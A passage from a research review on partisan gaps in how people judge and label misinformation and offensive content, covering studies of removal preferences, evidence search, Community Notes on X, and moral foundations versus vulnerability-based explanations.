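Participants still rated 20% of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate, and both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to believe headlines that favored their own party. Democrats rated 25% of pro-Democratic headlines and 11% of pro-Republican ones as accurate. Republicans rated 32% of pro-Republican headlines and 21% of pro-Democratic ones as accurate.

These differences in belief are too small to explain the gap in support for removal. On average, Democrats believed about 18% of the headlines and Republicans about 27%. If people only wanted to remove headlines they disbelieved, and both parties wanted to remove the same share of those headlines, that share would have to be 84% to produce the Democrats' overall figure of 69%. Republicans would then favor removal about 62% of the time, but they actually favored it 34% of the time.

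The evidence for party promotion is less secure. Democrats' belief in a headline rose by 14 points when it helped their party. Under the same assumptions, that rise alone would cut their support for removal from 75% to about 63%, close to the observed 64%. The assumptions are extreme, since some people probably want to remove headlines they half believe, but the calculation shows that differences in belief about the facts could explain much of the difference in support for removal.

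Appel and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. They first analyzed only the participants who rated a headline as inaccurate. The preference gap stayed the same size, and party promotion among Democrats shrank slightly but remained significant. This check is limited because people who accept a fact-check may differ from those who don't. Republicans who trust fact-checkers, for example, may be unusual among Republicans. The researchers found no significant differences in age, gender, income or education between this group and the full sample, but they could not rule out differences in unmeasured traits.

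In another check, the researchers kept all the participants but used only the eight headlines that both parties rated as inaccurate on average, with the parties' average ratings no more than half a point apart on a four-point scale. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want these headlines removed, and still showed party promotion. Eight headlines is a small sample, though the result held when the researchers applied a stricter rule that left even fewer.

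The remaining check was a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate variable, here belief in the headline, from the rest. Among Democrats, support for removal was 10.3 points lower in this analysis when a headline helped their party. About 6.5 points of that effect ran through belief, leaving about 3.9 points for party promotion in the strict sense. For reporting a headline as harmful, the total effect was 10.9 points, but only 3.5 ran through belief. The split is correct only if no unmeasured factor affects both belief and support for removal. General distrust of fact-checkers could plausibly affect both, though the researchers calculated that such a factor would have to be fairly strong to overturn their conclusion.

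Strict party promotion had an effect of about 4 points on removal, compared with a preference gap of 30 points or more. This effect was larger for harm reports, perhaps because party loyalty can more easily influence whether people call something harmful than what they decide to do with a headline already labeled false.

The lack of party promotion among Republicans is a little surprising, because they too were more likely to believe headlines that helped their party. Many of them may object to removal itself, so that it matters little to them whether a headline is true or which party it helps. The large share who called removal censorship supports this explanation. Republicans show at least as much party loyalty as Democrats when they rate other people's fact-checks on X, so this result does not mean that they are less partisan in general.

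The experiment does not show where the preference gap comes from. Appel and colleagues suggest that people may join a party that shares their values, or may adopt its leaders' views on removal. Republicans might also oppose removal because they think platforms target them. Some of this could change quickly, since a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek found that Democrats were then the stronger defenders of free speech. The headlines were all political, so the gap might be smaller for false headlines on other topics, such as a fake cancer cure.

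### When raters look for evidence

If a partisan gap in misinformation labels comes partly from ignorance of the facts, it should shrink when raters look things up. Resnick and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 374 articles, 368 of which were still online when the journalists rated them. They randomly assigned US raters to three conditions. One group read and rated each article. Another also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The third did not search but reviewed up to four of the searchers' links, including the most popular among liberals and the most popular among conservatives. In every condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article.

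The researchers averaged the liberal ratings and the conservative ratings of each article and correlated the two sets of averages:

| | No research | Own search | Reviewing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political articles (first collection) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Non-political articles (first collection) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

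In the first collection, looking at evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together, especially on political articles. It made almost no difference in the second, which consisted of the day's most popular articles from several kinds of news site. Facebook's software had flagged the articles in the first collection as worth checking, and the research team that assembled it had kept only those with a factual claim in the headline or opening lines. Such claims may be easier to look up, which could explain the difference.

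Only a small part of the increase in correlation seems to come from raters becoming less erratic rather than less partisan. Based on the agreement between individual raters, two random panels of 18 would correlate at an estimated 0.93 without research, 0.94 with searching and 0.95 with supplied links. The correlation between liberals and conservatives was lower than these estimates by about 0.11, 0.06 and 0.05, so research roughly halved the gap. However, correlation misses uniform differences in scores, and would have been 1 even if conservatives had scored every article exactly one point lower than liberals did.

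Raters who put up with a demanding task may also be more careful people. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research. But this can't explain the result for the link reviewers, who had the highest agreement even though 39% of them passed.

To compare lay panels with journalists, the researchers measured how well each panel's average rating predicted the rating of a journalist who was not on the panel. The score was 0.65 when one journalist's rating was used to predict another's, and 0.73 when the average of three was used to predict a fourth's. Without research, about eight lay raters did as well as one journalist, but 54 could not match two. When each rater searched for evidence, three or four matched one journalist and about 15 matched three. Raters who reviewed shared links agreed with each other more than those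 who searched, but 54 of them did not match three journalists. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

The 15-rater figure depends somewhat on which articles were used. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the articles, 18 raters who searched beat three journalists in only 66% of the samples, while 54 raters did so in 97%.

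Liberals' ratings were closer to the journalists' than conservatives' were. After searching, a group of about seven liberals did as well as three journalists, while a group of 18 conservatives did not match two. Liberals may have been better at the task, or the journalists may have shared their politics. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish bias from expertise from their data, which limits how far journalists' verdicts can show that one party's raters are worse.

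Not every study finds that party predicts ratings. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Udine, reports an experiment in which 302 US workers judged 180 statements by Republicans, Democrats and members of Australia's Liberal and Labor parties. PolitiFact in the United States or RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia had already checked each statement. Neither the workers' own party nor its combination with the speaker's party significantly predicted whether they rated statements as truer or falser than the fact-checkers had (p = 0.232 and p = 0.112, respectively).

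This evidence of neutrality is weaker than it seems. American workers had no party of their own to defend in the Australian statements, which would dilute any partisan effect. Only about 80 of the workers were Republicans, and just 11% of the people who started the task finished it. The more workers liked a speaker, the more they tended to overrate the truth of that speaker's statements (a correlation of 0.25). Loyalty may therefore have affected the ratings through attitudes to particular politicians, which a party label captures only roughly.

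The workers in Soprano's study also overestimated the truth of Labor statements by about half a point on average, but of Liberal ones by less than a tenth of a point. They probably knew little about either party, so the difference may come from the statements chosen. The same could happen with American parties, where a researcher might easily mistake it for partisanship.

### Telling true from false

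A rater who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones but also reject all the true ones. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, measures discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, separately from response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, applied this method to the original data from 31 US experiments, with 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. Participants were right about 68% of the time, and equally often for true and false headlines. Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap in discrimination scores was 0.42, about a third of the average score of 1.19. Republicans were also slightly more likely to call a headline true, whether or not it was.

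Supporters of both parties were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their politics, whether or not it was true (response bias). Political fit had no clear effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination), so they did not seem to be drawing on better knowledge of their own side's affairs. The researchers found no credible difference between the parties in the strength of this bias.

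Democrats can therefore be better at telling true headlines from false ones even if both parties favor their own side equally. But the choice of headlines can also create the appearance of such an advantage. Suppose that neither party can tell true from false, and that each accepts 70% of the headlines it likes and 50% of the rest. If the true headlines in a study all please Democrats and the false ones all please Republicans, Democrats will accept 70% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones, while Republicans will accept 50% of the true and 70% of the false. Democrats will then appear better at telling true from false, even though both groups judge headlines in the same way.

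Sultan and colleagues reduced this problem by including each headline's political slant in the same model as party. But the headlines still differed in other ways, since the false ones came mainly from fact-checking sites and the true ones largely from mainstream news outlets. People who read those outlets would have an advantage, because participants were far more likely to accept headlines they found familiar. Most of the experiments also used equal numbers of true and false headlines, unlike a real news feed. The Democratic advantage is well established for the headlines researchers use, but less well established for everything people read online.

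Careful thinkers were better at telling true from false, and this effect (0.66) was larger than that of party. But in Sultan's analysis, people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were slightly more influenced by whether a headline suited their side. The researchers advise caution about this result because the effect was small and earlier studies conflict. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* also found that more reflective people were better at telling true from false, but it found no link between reflective thinking and favoring one's own side. Screening raters for reasoning ability would probably make misinformation labels more accurate, but neither study found evidence that it would make them less partisan.

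### Partisans as fact-checkers on X

Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks, began as a pilot called Birdwatch when the platform was still Twitter. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied that pilot. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats in the pilot were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's.

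The ratings of other people's fact-checks were just as partisan:

| | Democrats' fact-checks rated helpful | Republicans' fact-checks rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Each group of raters strongly preferred its own party's fact-checks, by 40 points among Democrats and 61 among Republicans. A difference in quality can't explain this alone, because both groups would then have preferred the same party's work. Raters may have believed that the other side's notes were wrong, so the figures don't distinguish party promotion from a fact gap. They do show that a fact-check from the other side often fails to close that gap.

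People who check a tweet for partisan reasons can still be right about it. Allen and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to evaluate 57 tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed in 86% of cases. If members of each party look for the other's falsehoods, together they could catch many of them. But 57 tweets is a small sample, agreement from one professional is a lenient standard, and the evaluation didn't cover misleading tweets that nobody flagged.

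Partisanship can also affect how well people write notes together. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 people write notes on political posts, first alone and then in pairs that discussed the post in a chat. Partners saw each other's party affiliation in only some of the pairs. Experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10, and Democrats and Republicans recruited online also rated the notes.

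Experts rated the individual notes 2.9 on average and the joint notes 3.4. Because everybody wrote alone first, some of that gain may come from having a second try. The researchers randomly assigned whether partners knew each other's party, so comparing these two groups avoids the problem. Joint notes improved on individual ones by 0.76 points when partners did not know, but by only 0.16 when they did. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans followed the same pattern, with no gain at all when partners knew each other's party.

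The loss occurred in same-party pairs as well as mixed pairs, so hostility to an opponent cannot fully explain it. Partners who knew each other's party added less text, but this accounted for only part of the difference. The chats showed no significant difference in how much partners disagreed or brought up politics. Displaying party labels caused the loss in this experiment, but how it did so is largely unclear.

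Mixed pairs had an advantage only on posts from Republican accounts, where they gained 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On posts from Democratic accounts, the makeup of the pair made no significant difference.

### Biased raters or unequal sharing

Users and fact-checkers flag posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. This difference alone doesn't show whether the raters are biased, although critics see it as a sign that they are. For example, if both parties post equally often, but 4% of one party's posts are false and 2% of the other's, an unbiased rater will flag twice as many posts from the first party.

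Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to avoid partisan bias among raters by using Community Notes, where a note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This should make it hard for a one-sided group to get an unfair note approved. Posts by Republicans received 60% of the 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and 70% of the 19,569 rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as posts by Democrats. The Republican share of helpful notes was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%).

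Bias among note writers would explain the 60%, but it does not easily explain why the share rose to 70% after people from both sides voted. If Democrats had written unfair notes about Republicans, Republican raters should have blocked many of them and the share should have fallen. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 were rated helpful, so the rule does stop notes that appeal to only one side.

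Renault and colleagues also considered whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers used only one of their three methods to infer users' politics in this sample. With that method alone, Republicans had 1.7 times as many flagged posts as Democrats, which is the fairer figure to compare with the sample.

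The comparison is also weak because a random sample mostly reflects ordinary users, while contributors prefer to check large accounts. If Republicans ran more of the large accounts that attract notes, they would receive more notes even if their posts were no less accurate. In Renault's regression, which controlled for follower counts, a note on a Republican's post still had 63% higher odds of being rated helpful. But that figure depends on the quality of the proposed notes. Hundreds of weak notes on Biden's posts lower the success rate for notes about Democrats, regardless of how accurate Democrats' posts are.

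Ratings also continue after a note appears. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Users who shared the note writer's views tended to support a displayed note, while users with opposing views tended to vote it down. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear than those on posts by right-leaning authors. Those notes may have been weaker, or left-leaning users may have been more determined to remove them. Either way, the partisan balance of displayed notes depends partly on when researchers count them.

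Who chooses the posts also matters. X lets ordinary users ask for a note on a post, and the Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs paper cites evidence that these requests disproportionately target Democrats, while contributors more often add notes to Republicans' posts. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,685 posts with at least five requests each. Republicans' posts were more likely than Democrats' to receive a note, and so were posts that a language model, GPT-4.1, had scored as more misleading. This suggests that contributors were responding at least partly to content, though the model's scores could also have a political slant.

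Evidence from outside Community Notes also points to unequal sharing. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* tracked how often US politicians linked to untrustworthy websites. According to one database of website quality, such sites rose from 5.9% of Republicans' links in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, but stayed below 1% of Democrats' links. A second, independently compiled database showed a similar rise for Republicans. Both databases rate whole websites, however, so a link counted as untrustworthy may lead to a true story.

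The people who rate websites could also be biased, an objection that Mosleh and Rand (2022) partly answer in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*. They found that users who followed politicians and other public figures with worse fact-checking records shared news from lower-quality outlets and were more likely to be conservative. The link with outlet quality appeared whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people had rated the outlets, and a liberal slant among the professionals would not explain the balanced groups' result. But the public figures' records came from PolitiFact, so the choice of which statements to check could still have affected those records.

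Republicans probably shared more false and misleading content than Democrats on X during the period Renault and colleagues studied, though the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. The raters could still be biased, and the Birdwatch ratings are hard to explain without some favoritism on both sides. A better measurement would draw posts at random from each party, hide who wrote them, and have equal numbers of liberals and conservatives search for evidence before rating them. Nobody would then choose which posts to check, and any remaining disagreement could be compared directly with the difference between the parties' posts.

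## Moral foundations and rival explanations of the gap

Looking up evidence can help raters agree on whether an article is misleading, but not on whether a swear word is offensive. Psychologists have mostly turned to moral values to explain disagreements that evidence can't settle. According to the best-known account, moral foundations theory, people have several separate moral concerns, and liberals and conservatives weigh them differently. According to its main rival, both sides want to protect victims from harm but disagree about who is easily harmed.

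### The five foundations

According to the psychologists who developed the theory, including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, evolution gave people a shared set of moral intuitions, and each culture builds on some more than others. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* lists five:

- Care covers sympathy, compassion and looking after others.
- Fairness covers rights and justice.
- Loyalty covers patriotism and standing by one's own group.
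- Authority covers respect for tradition and social order.
- Purity covers moral disgust and the idea of treating the body as a temple.

Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they mostly protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because they hold groups together. In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than conservatives did, while conservatives endorsed the other three more. Castilla-Estévez (2026) summarizes the theory in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* as holding that liberals' morality consists mainly of care and fairness, whereas conservatives give weight to all five foundations, including care.

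Researchers usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. On some items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. On others, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. Researchers average the answers into a score for each foundation. A revised version has separate scores for equality and proportionality, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

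The questionnaire can show that liberals and conservatives answer differently, but not that five distinct mental mechanisms produce their answers. Critics dispute this part of the theory most.

### What the theory predicts for offensive content

A complaint about the weather that is full of swear words has no obvious victim, so a rater has little reason to object on grounds of care or fairness. It may still seem coarse (purity) or ill-mannered (authority), so conservatives should find it more offensive than liberals do. Conservatives in Sap's larger study did react to swearing this way.

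A slur against a minority group hurts people and denies them equal standing, so it mainly concerns care and fairness, and liberals should find it more offensive than conservatives do. Blasphemy should offend conservatives more because it violates purity and, for believers, disrespects God's authority. Conservatives should also object more to insulting a police officer, which flouts authority, and to burning a flag, which shows disloyalty.

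Real posts often involve several moral foundations at once. A joke about a police officer's funeral is disrespectful to the police and cruel to the family, so a liberal and a conservative might both label it offensive for different reasons, and the difference in their values would not show up in the labels.

This flexibility also makes the theory harder to test. Li and colleagues found that conservatives rated requests to AI assistants as more harmful than liberals did, which fits the theory if requests about drugs or sex raise purity concerns. But if liberals had given the higher ratings, one could have explained the result by their concern for care instead. For a fair test, researchers would need to decide which foundation each item concerns before they see the ratings.

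### How much liberals and conservatives differ

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 605 effect sizes from 89 samples. The data covered 33,804 people from independent samples and another 192,870 who had filled in the questionnaire on YourMorals.org, a research website. The basic pattern held up, but it varied between samples and was weaker than earlier work had suggested. In an analysis of samples from outside the United States, which Castilla-Estévez describes as giving results quite similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues, the average correlations were:

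| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Variance shared with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% |

Liberals and conservatives differ least on care. If moral foundations explained most of the gap in harm labels, slurs should divide raters less than blasphemy or disrespect for the police. Sap found the opposite for the two kinds of content that can be compared, with anti-Black posts dividing raters more than swearing. The gap on swearing may be small because purity has little to do with how people react to it, but that wouldn't explain why the gap on anti-Black posts is so large.

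The averages also hide differences between demographic groups. *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) reports that conservative women in the Kivikangas data were about as concerned with care as liberal women, so the gap on care came from men. Among Black Americans in representative samples, conservatism was only very weakly linked to authority and purity. Estimates of raters' moral values based on ideology will therefore be less accurate for Black raters than for white ones.

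The YourMorals.org effects were about twice as large as those from independent samples. People who seek out a website about morality probably have an unusual interest in the subject and more extreme views. In an article for the psychology society SPSP, Kivikangas writes that liberals and conservatives differed less among people with little interest in politics, and didn't differ at all among those who were Black or Hispanic. Raters who sign up to earn money are probably less engaged than visitors to YourMorals.org, so the smaller estimates apply better to them.

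Castilla-Estévez also found that the links between ideology and some foundations were stronger in more individualistic countries and weaker where traditional values were stronger. The labels at the ends of the political scale may matter too. In the Kivikangas analysis, a liberal-conservative scale was more closely tied to the binding foundations, and a left-right scale to care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two scales, so this result is less certain.

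Even where ideology and the moral foundations are correlated, the foundations may not explain why people see an issue as moral. *Values in Context* (Teas, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 3,327 people. The studies tested whether care and fairness predicted moral conviction (the sense that one's view on an issue rests on right and wrong) more strongly among liberals, and the binding foundations more strongly among conservatives. Political differences appeared but varied across the four issues studied, and often didn't match the theory. The paper suggests that authority may be partly a matter of convention. If so, a conservative might find an insult to a judge improper, and label it offensive, without thinking it immoral.

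### Tests on raters

The most direct evidence about labels comes from research on culture. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues had more than 4,000 people in 21 countries judge how offensive texts were and fill in a moral foundations questionnaire. Differences in how much raters valued care and purity partly explained the regional differences in offensiveness ratings. The team also released D3CODE, a dataset of over 4,500 sentences with labels from raters in the same 21 countries and scores for those raters' moral values. A 2025 study of image safety used raters' written comments instead of a questionnaire, and harm ratings were higher when those comments expressed care, equality or purity.

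Davani's team examined how labels relate to moral values and region, but not to political ideology. Sap and colleagues measured politics but not the five moral foundations. The image study connects labels to the moral language in a comment, but that language may be a result of the rating as much as a cause, since someone who has just called an image harmful will naturally write about harm. The meta-analyses cover ideology and foundations, but not labels.

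Researchers can't simply combine these results. Suppose conservatism correlates at 0.36 with purity in one sample, and purity correlates at 0.30 with offensiveness ratings in another. If ideology affected ratings only through purity, the correlation between ideology and ratings would be 0.36 × 0.30, or about 0.11. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.78 to almost 1. To show that moral foundations explain the political gap in labels, a study needs to measure ideology, moral foundations and ratings in the same raters.

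### One moral concern, different victims

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that political disagreement doesn't require separate moral foundations. They start from the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that an act seems immoral to the extent that someone appears to be intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. Even if everyone judges by harm, people can disagree because they differ in their assumptions of vulnerability, or beliefs about who or what is especially easy to harm, mistreat or victimize. If one rater thinks of undocumented immigrants as families in danger and another thinks of them as tough people who can look after themselves, the two could react differently to the same joke about deportation even if they care equally about victims.

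Womick and colleagues also argue that moral foundations theory is circular. Researchers use its questionnaire to collect people's moral judgments about sex and religion, score the answers as purity, and then use that score to explain the same kind of judgments. Assumptions of vulnerability are supposed to avoid this problem, because the belief that children are easily hurt is not itself a moral view.

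The published paper reports twelve studies. In an earlier version with eight, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues give more detail. Participants rated how far they thought each target was "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimization, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researchers asked about special vulnerability because nearly everyone agrees that all people can feel pain. The targets fell into four groups:

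| Group and targets | Average vulnerability | Correlation with conservatism | Same correlation among religious Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Environment: rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| The Othered: undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| The Powerful: authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
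| The Divine: God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The first two columns of figures come from a sample of 932 Americans and the last from 1,832 religious Americans. Liberals distinguished sharply between very vulnerable and nearly invulnerable targets. Conservatives distinguished less sharply, but they too rated immigrants and the environment as more vulnerable than police officers and God.

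The link between conservatism and seeing the Divine as vulnerable nearly vanished in the religious sample. The link in the general sample may therefore mostly reflect a difference between religious and nonreligious people. A liberal churchgoer might react to blasphemy much as a conservative one does, and a study that recorded only politics would not show this.

### Does vulnerability explain the political gap?

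One of the studies resembles a harm-rating task. Four hundred Americans judged the immorality of six scenarios, such as students burning a flag, a gallery letting visitors write swear words in a Bible, and a florist refusing to work with a gay couple. They also rated how vulnerable each scenario's target was.

Adding vulnerability to the regression shrank the coefficient for conservatism, as expected if vulnerability accounts for part of the political gap. The coefficient went from −0.47 to −0.29 for the three scenarios that usually trouble liberals more, and from 0.39 to 0.26 for the three that usually trouble conservatives more. Statistically, vulnerability therefore accounted for about a third of the link between ideology and moral judgment. It also explained a further 10 or 11% of the variance in the judgments.

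The published paper adds a direct comparison with moral foundations. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that 484 people gave their positions on eight issues, including transgender rights and health insurance rules. Vulnerability ratings predicted these positions beyond what moral foundations could explain, and predicted them much better than foundations did on issues involving the environment or marginalized groups. Overall, the researchers conclude that vulnerability "usually" explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than foundations did.

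A rough calculation suggests that vulnerability also fits the labels on anti-Black posts better than care and fairness do. Conservatism had a correlation of −0.32 with the combined care and fairness score in the sample of 932, and −0.37 with Sap's offensiveness ratings. If ideology affected Sap's ratings only through care and fairness, that score would need a correlation of 0.37 / 0.32, or 1.16, with the ratings, which is impossible. Allowing for the questionnaire's imprecision lowers the figure only to about 1. The vulnerability of the Othered would need a correlation of 0.37 / 0.47, or 0.79, which is very high but possible. The two samples are different, and the Othered group in Womick's study didn't include Black people, so this is only a guide. The loyalty foundation could also contribute, if people who put great weight on it are less troubled by insults to outsiders.

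These correlations don't show that beliefs about vulnerability cause moral judgments. For that, the researchers ran an experiment with 506 people, who read about a homeless man asking a chief executive for money near the entrance to a garage as it was getting dark. She is rich, but she hurries past. One group first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, a second wrote about how the homeless man might be, and a third wrote nothing. They then judged her behavior from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong):

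| Writing task | Vulnerability of CEOs | Wrongness of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 4.34 |
| About the executive | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| About the homeless man | 2.23 | 4.38 |

Writing about the executive's vulnerability made her refusal seem less wrong. Writing about the homeless man's vulnerability made no detectable difference compared with writing nothing (p = 0.96), although Dolan's account implies that it did. Most people already consider homeless people very vulnerable, so the task may have had little room to make him seem more vulnerable.

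Changes in beliefs about CEOs accounted for 0.17 points of the difference in wrongness between the two writing groups, and changes in beliefs about homeless people accounted for 0.08. If these estimates are on the same scale as the averages, together they account for about half of the 0.53-point difference.

The scenario may explain some of the rest. Anyone who pictures a woman alone near a garage at dusk will probably think about her safety, which gives her a good reason to hurry whether or not executives in general are easy to harm. A version set in a busy hotel lobby would be a cleaner test.

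The experiment supports the claim that thinking about vulnerability can change a moral judgment. It doesn't show that liberals and conservatives came to disagree this way, which would be hard to test in any experiment because people form such beliefs over many years.

### How foundations theorists could reply

Vulnerability has an advantage in these comparisons because the researchers often asked about the same target twice, once to measure its perceived vulnerability and once to measure reactions to a story about it. Even if moral foundations theory is correct, a person's view of whether state troopers are easily mistreated should predict that person's reaction to a story about state troopers better than a general score for authority does.

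The researchers partly answered this point with a study in which 403 people read only abstract definitions of the four groups. Dolan reports that the same political differences appeared, which shows that they don't depend on particular examples. But a fair test would also need to compare how well the abstract ratings and the foundation scores predict moral judgments.

The charge of circularity also applies, at least in part, to the rival theory. "Mistreatment" and "victimization" are moral words. A person who thinks police officers deserve more respect may call them "especially vulnerable to mistreatment" to express that opinion. The item about being harmed is more neutral, so reporting its results separately would help. The researchers tried to avoid deliberate answers by using a rapid task. A word such as "rainforest" flashed before an unfamiliar Chinese character, and participants guessed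 whether the character meant something vulnerable. Conservatism correlated much more weakly with these guesses than with the questionnaire answers (−0.15 versus −0.43 for the Othered, and a nonsignificant 0.09 versus 0.39 for the Divine). Rapid tasks tend to be noisier, which could weaken the correlations, but the drop is also consistent with people partly using the questionnaire to express their politics.

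Sacred objects are a harder case for a harm-based theory. On average, the 932 participants rated God, Jesus and the Bible close to "not at all vulnerable," at 1.78, but gave an immorality score of 2.86 to burning a Bible for fun or using a cross as firewood. They rated the Othered as far more vulnerable, at 3.87, but gave a slightly lower immorality score, 2.66, to reporting a family of illegal immigrants or making a transgender person use the bathroom of their birth sex. Something other than the target's vulnerability must affect these judgments, and purity is an obvious candidate. A defender of dyadic morality could say that the real victims of Bible burning are Christians, but the study didn't ask how vulnerable Christians are.

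Womick and colleagues argue instead that some people see sacred objects as literally alive. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more alive than liberals did, but the average rating across that study's 396 participants was 1.40 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. Perceived aliveness accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing these objects as vulnerable, so most of the link must come from something else, such as loyalty to what the objects stand for.

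Foundations theorists can also show that political differences in the foundations aren't just a product of how the usual questionnaire is worded. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* measured the foundations with a task based on trade-offs between them. Conservatism correlated more strongly with fairness on this task than on the questionnaire (−0.47 compared with −0.30), but less strongly with authority (0.39 compared with 0.50).

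In the vulnerability studies, different beliefs about victims explained some of the moral disagreement, but conservatism still predicted moral judgments after the researchers accounted for vulnerability. Differences in values could easily explain more of the disagreement. In *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (2026), Manne quotes Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, as saying that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with," but that claim goes beyond the studies' evidence.

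### Whose authority, whose loyalty?

Another objection is that the questionnaire may measure people's feelings about the groups it mentions. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) note that a question about loyalty to one's country will probably get different answers from one about loyalty to one's labor union. If the standard items had asked about unions, liberals might have scored higher on loyalty.

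Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested this idea in two experiments with 958 people by varying the wording of moral foundations measures. If the gap between liberals and conservatives exists simply because they have different values, it should stay the same whichever group an item is about. If it comes from conflict between political groups, each side should apply moral values more readily when its own side benefits. The effect of ideology depended on the target group, so the simple version of moral foundations theory can't be the whole explanation.

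Stewart and Morris (2021), in *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, found across three studies that liberals endorsed care and fairness more when the items concerned an outgroup, and conservatives endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more when the items concerned an ingroup. Values and group membership both seem to matter, since favoritism alone would have led both sides to favor their own group on all five foundations.

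A conservative who labels an insult to a police officer offensive may be defending authority in general or a group that conservatives like. A researcher could test which by asking the same rater about an insult to an authority that liberals tend to respect, such as a government climate scientist. Wiegand's raters took offense when a sentence distanced someone from something their group liked, which looks more like defending their side than defending authority in general.

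### Which comes first, ideology or morality?

Moral foundations theory usually treats moral values as the cause and ideology as the result. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, argue the reverse. They used two panel studies, which question the same people more than once, and one nationally representative survey, and found that political beliefs predicted moral foundations. On this view, someone might first become conservative, perhaps because of family or friends, and then learn to talk about authority and tradition.

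Explaining the labels depends heavily on whether moral foundations shape ideology or ideology shapes moral foundations, but a single survey can't show which comes first. Suppose that conservative raters tend to score high on authority and to label insults to the police as offensive. The same correlations would appear whether valuing authority led them to conservatism and to the label, or conservatism led them to value authority and to choose the label. A mediation analysis would give the same coefficients in either case, because the researcher chooses the order of the variables.

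Some psychologists think that something deeper drives both political ideology and moral foundations. In the motivated cognition account, people adopt conservatism partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty and justifies inequality. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* extends this account to the foundations, and its subtitle lists empathy among the underlying influences. Haidt and Graham have objected that such accounts treat conservative morality as a symptom to be explained away. Their objection concerns respect for conservatives and doesn't show that the account is false.

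The trade-off study gives the motivated cognition account some support. Authority and purity scores on the standard questionnaire correlated at 0.66 and 0.69 with right-wing authoritarianism, a trait that involves submission to authority. These high correlations suggest that the binding foundations and authoritarianism overlap heavily, though they don't show which is more basic.

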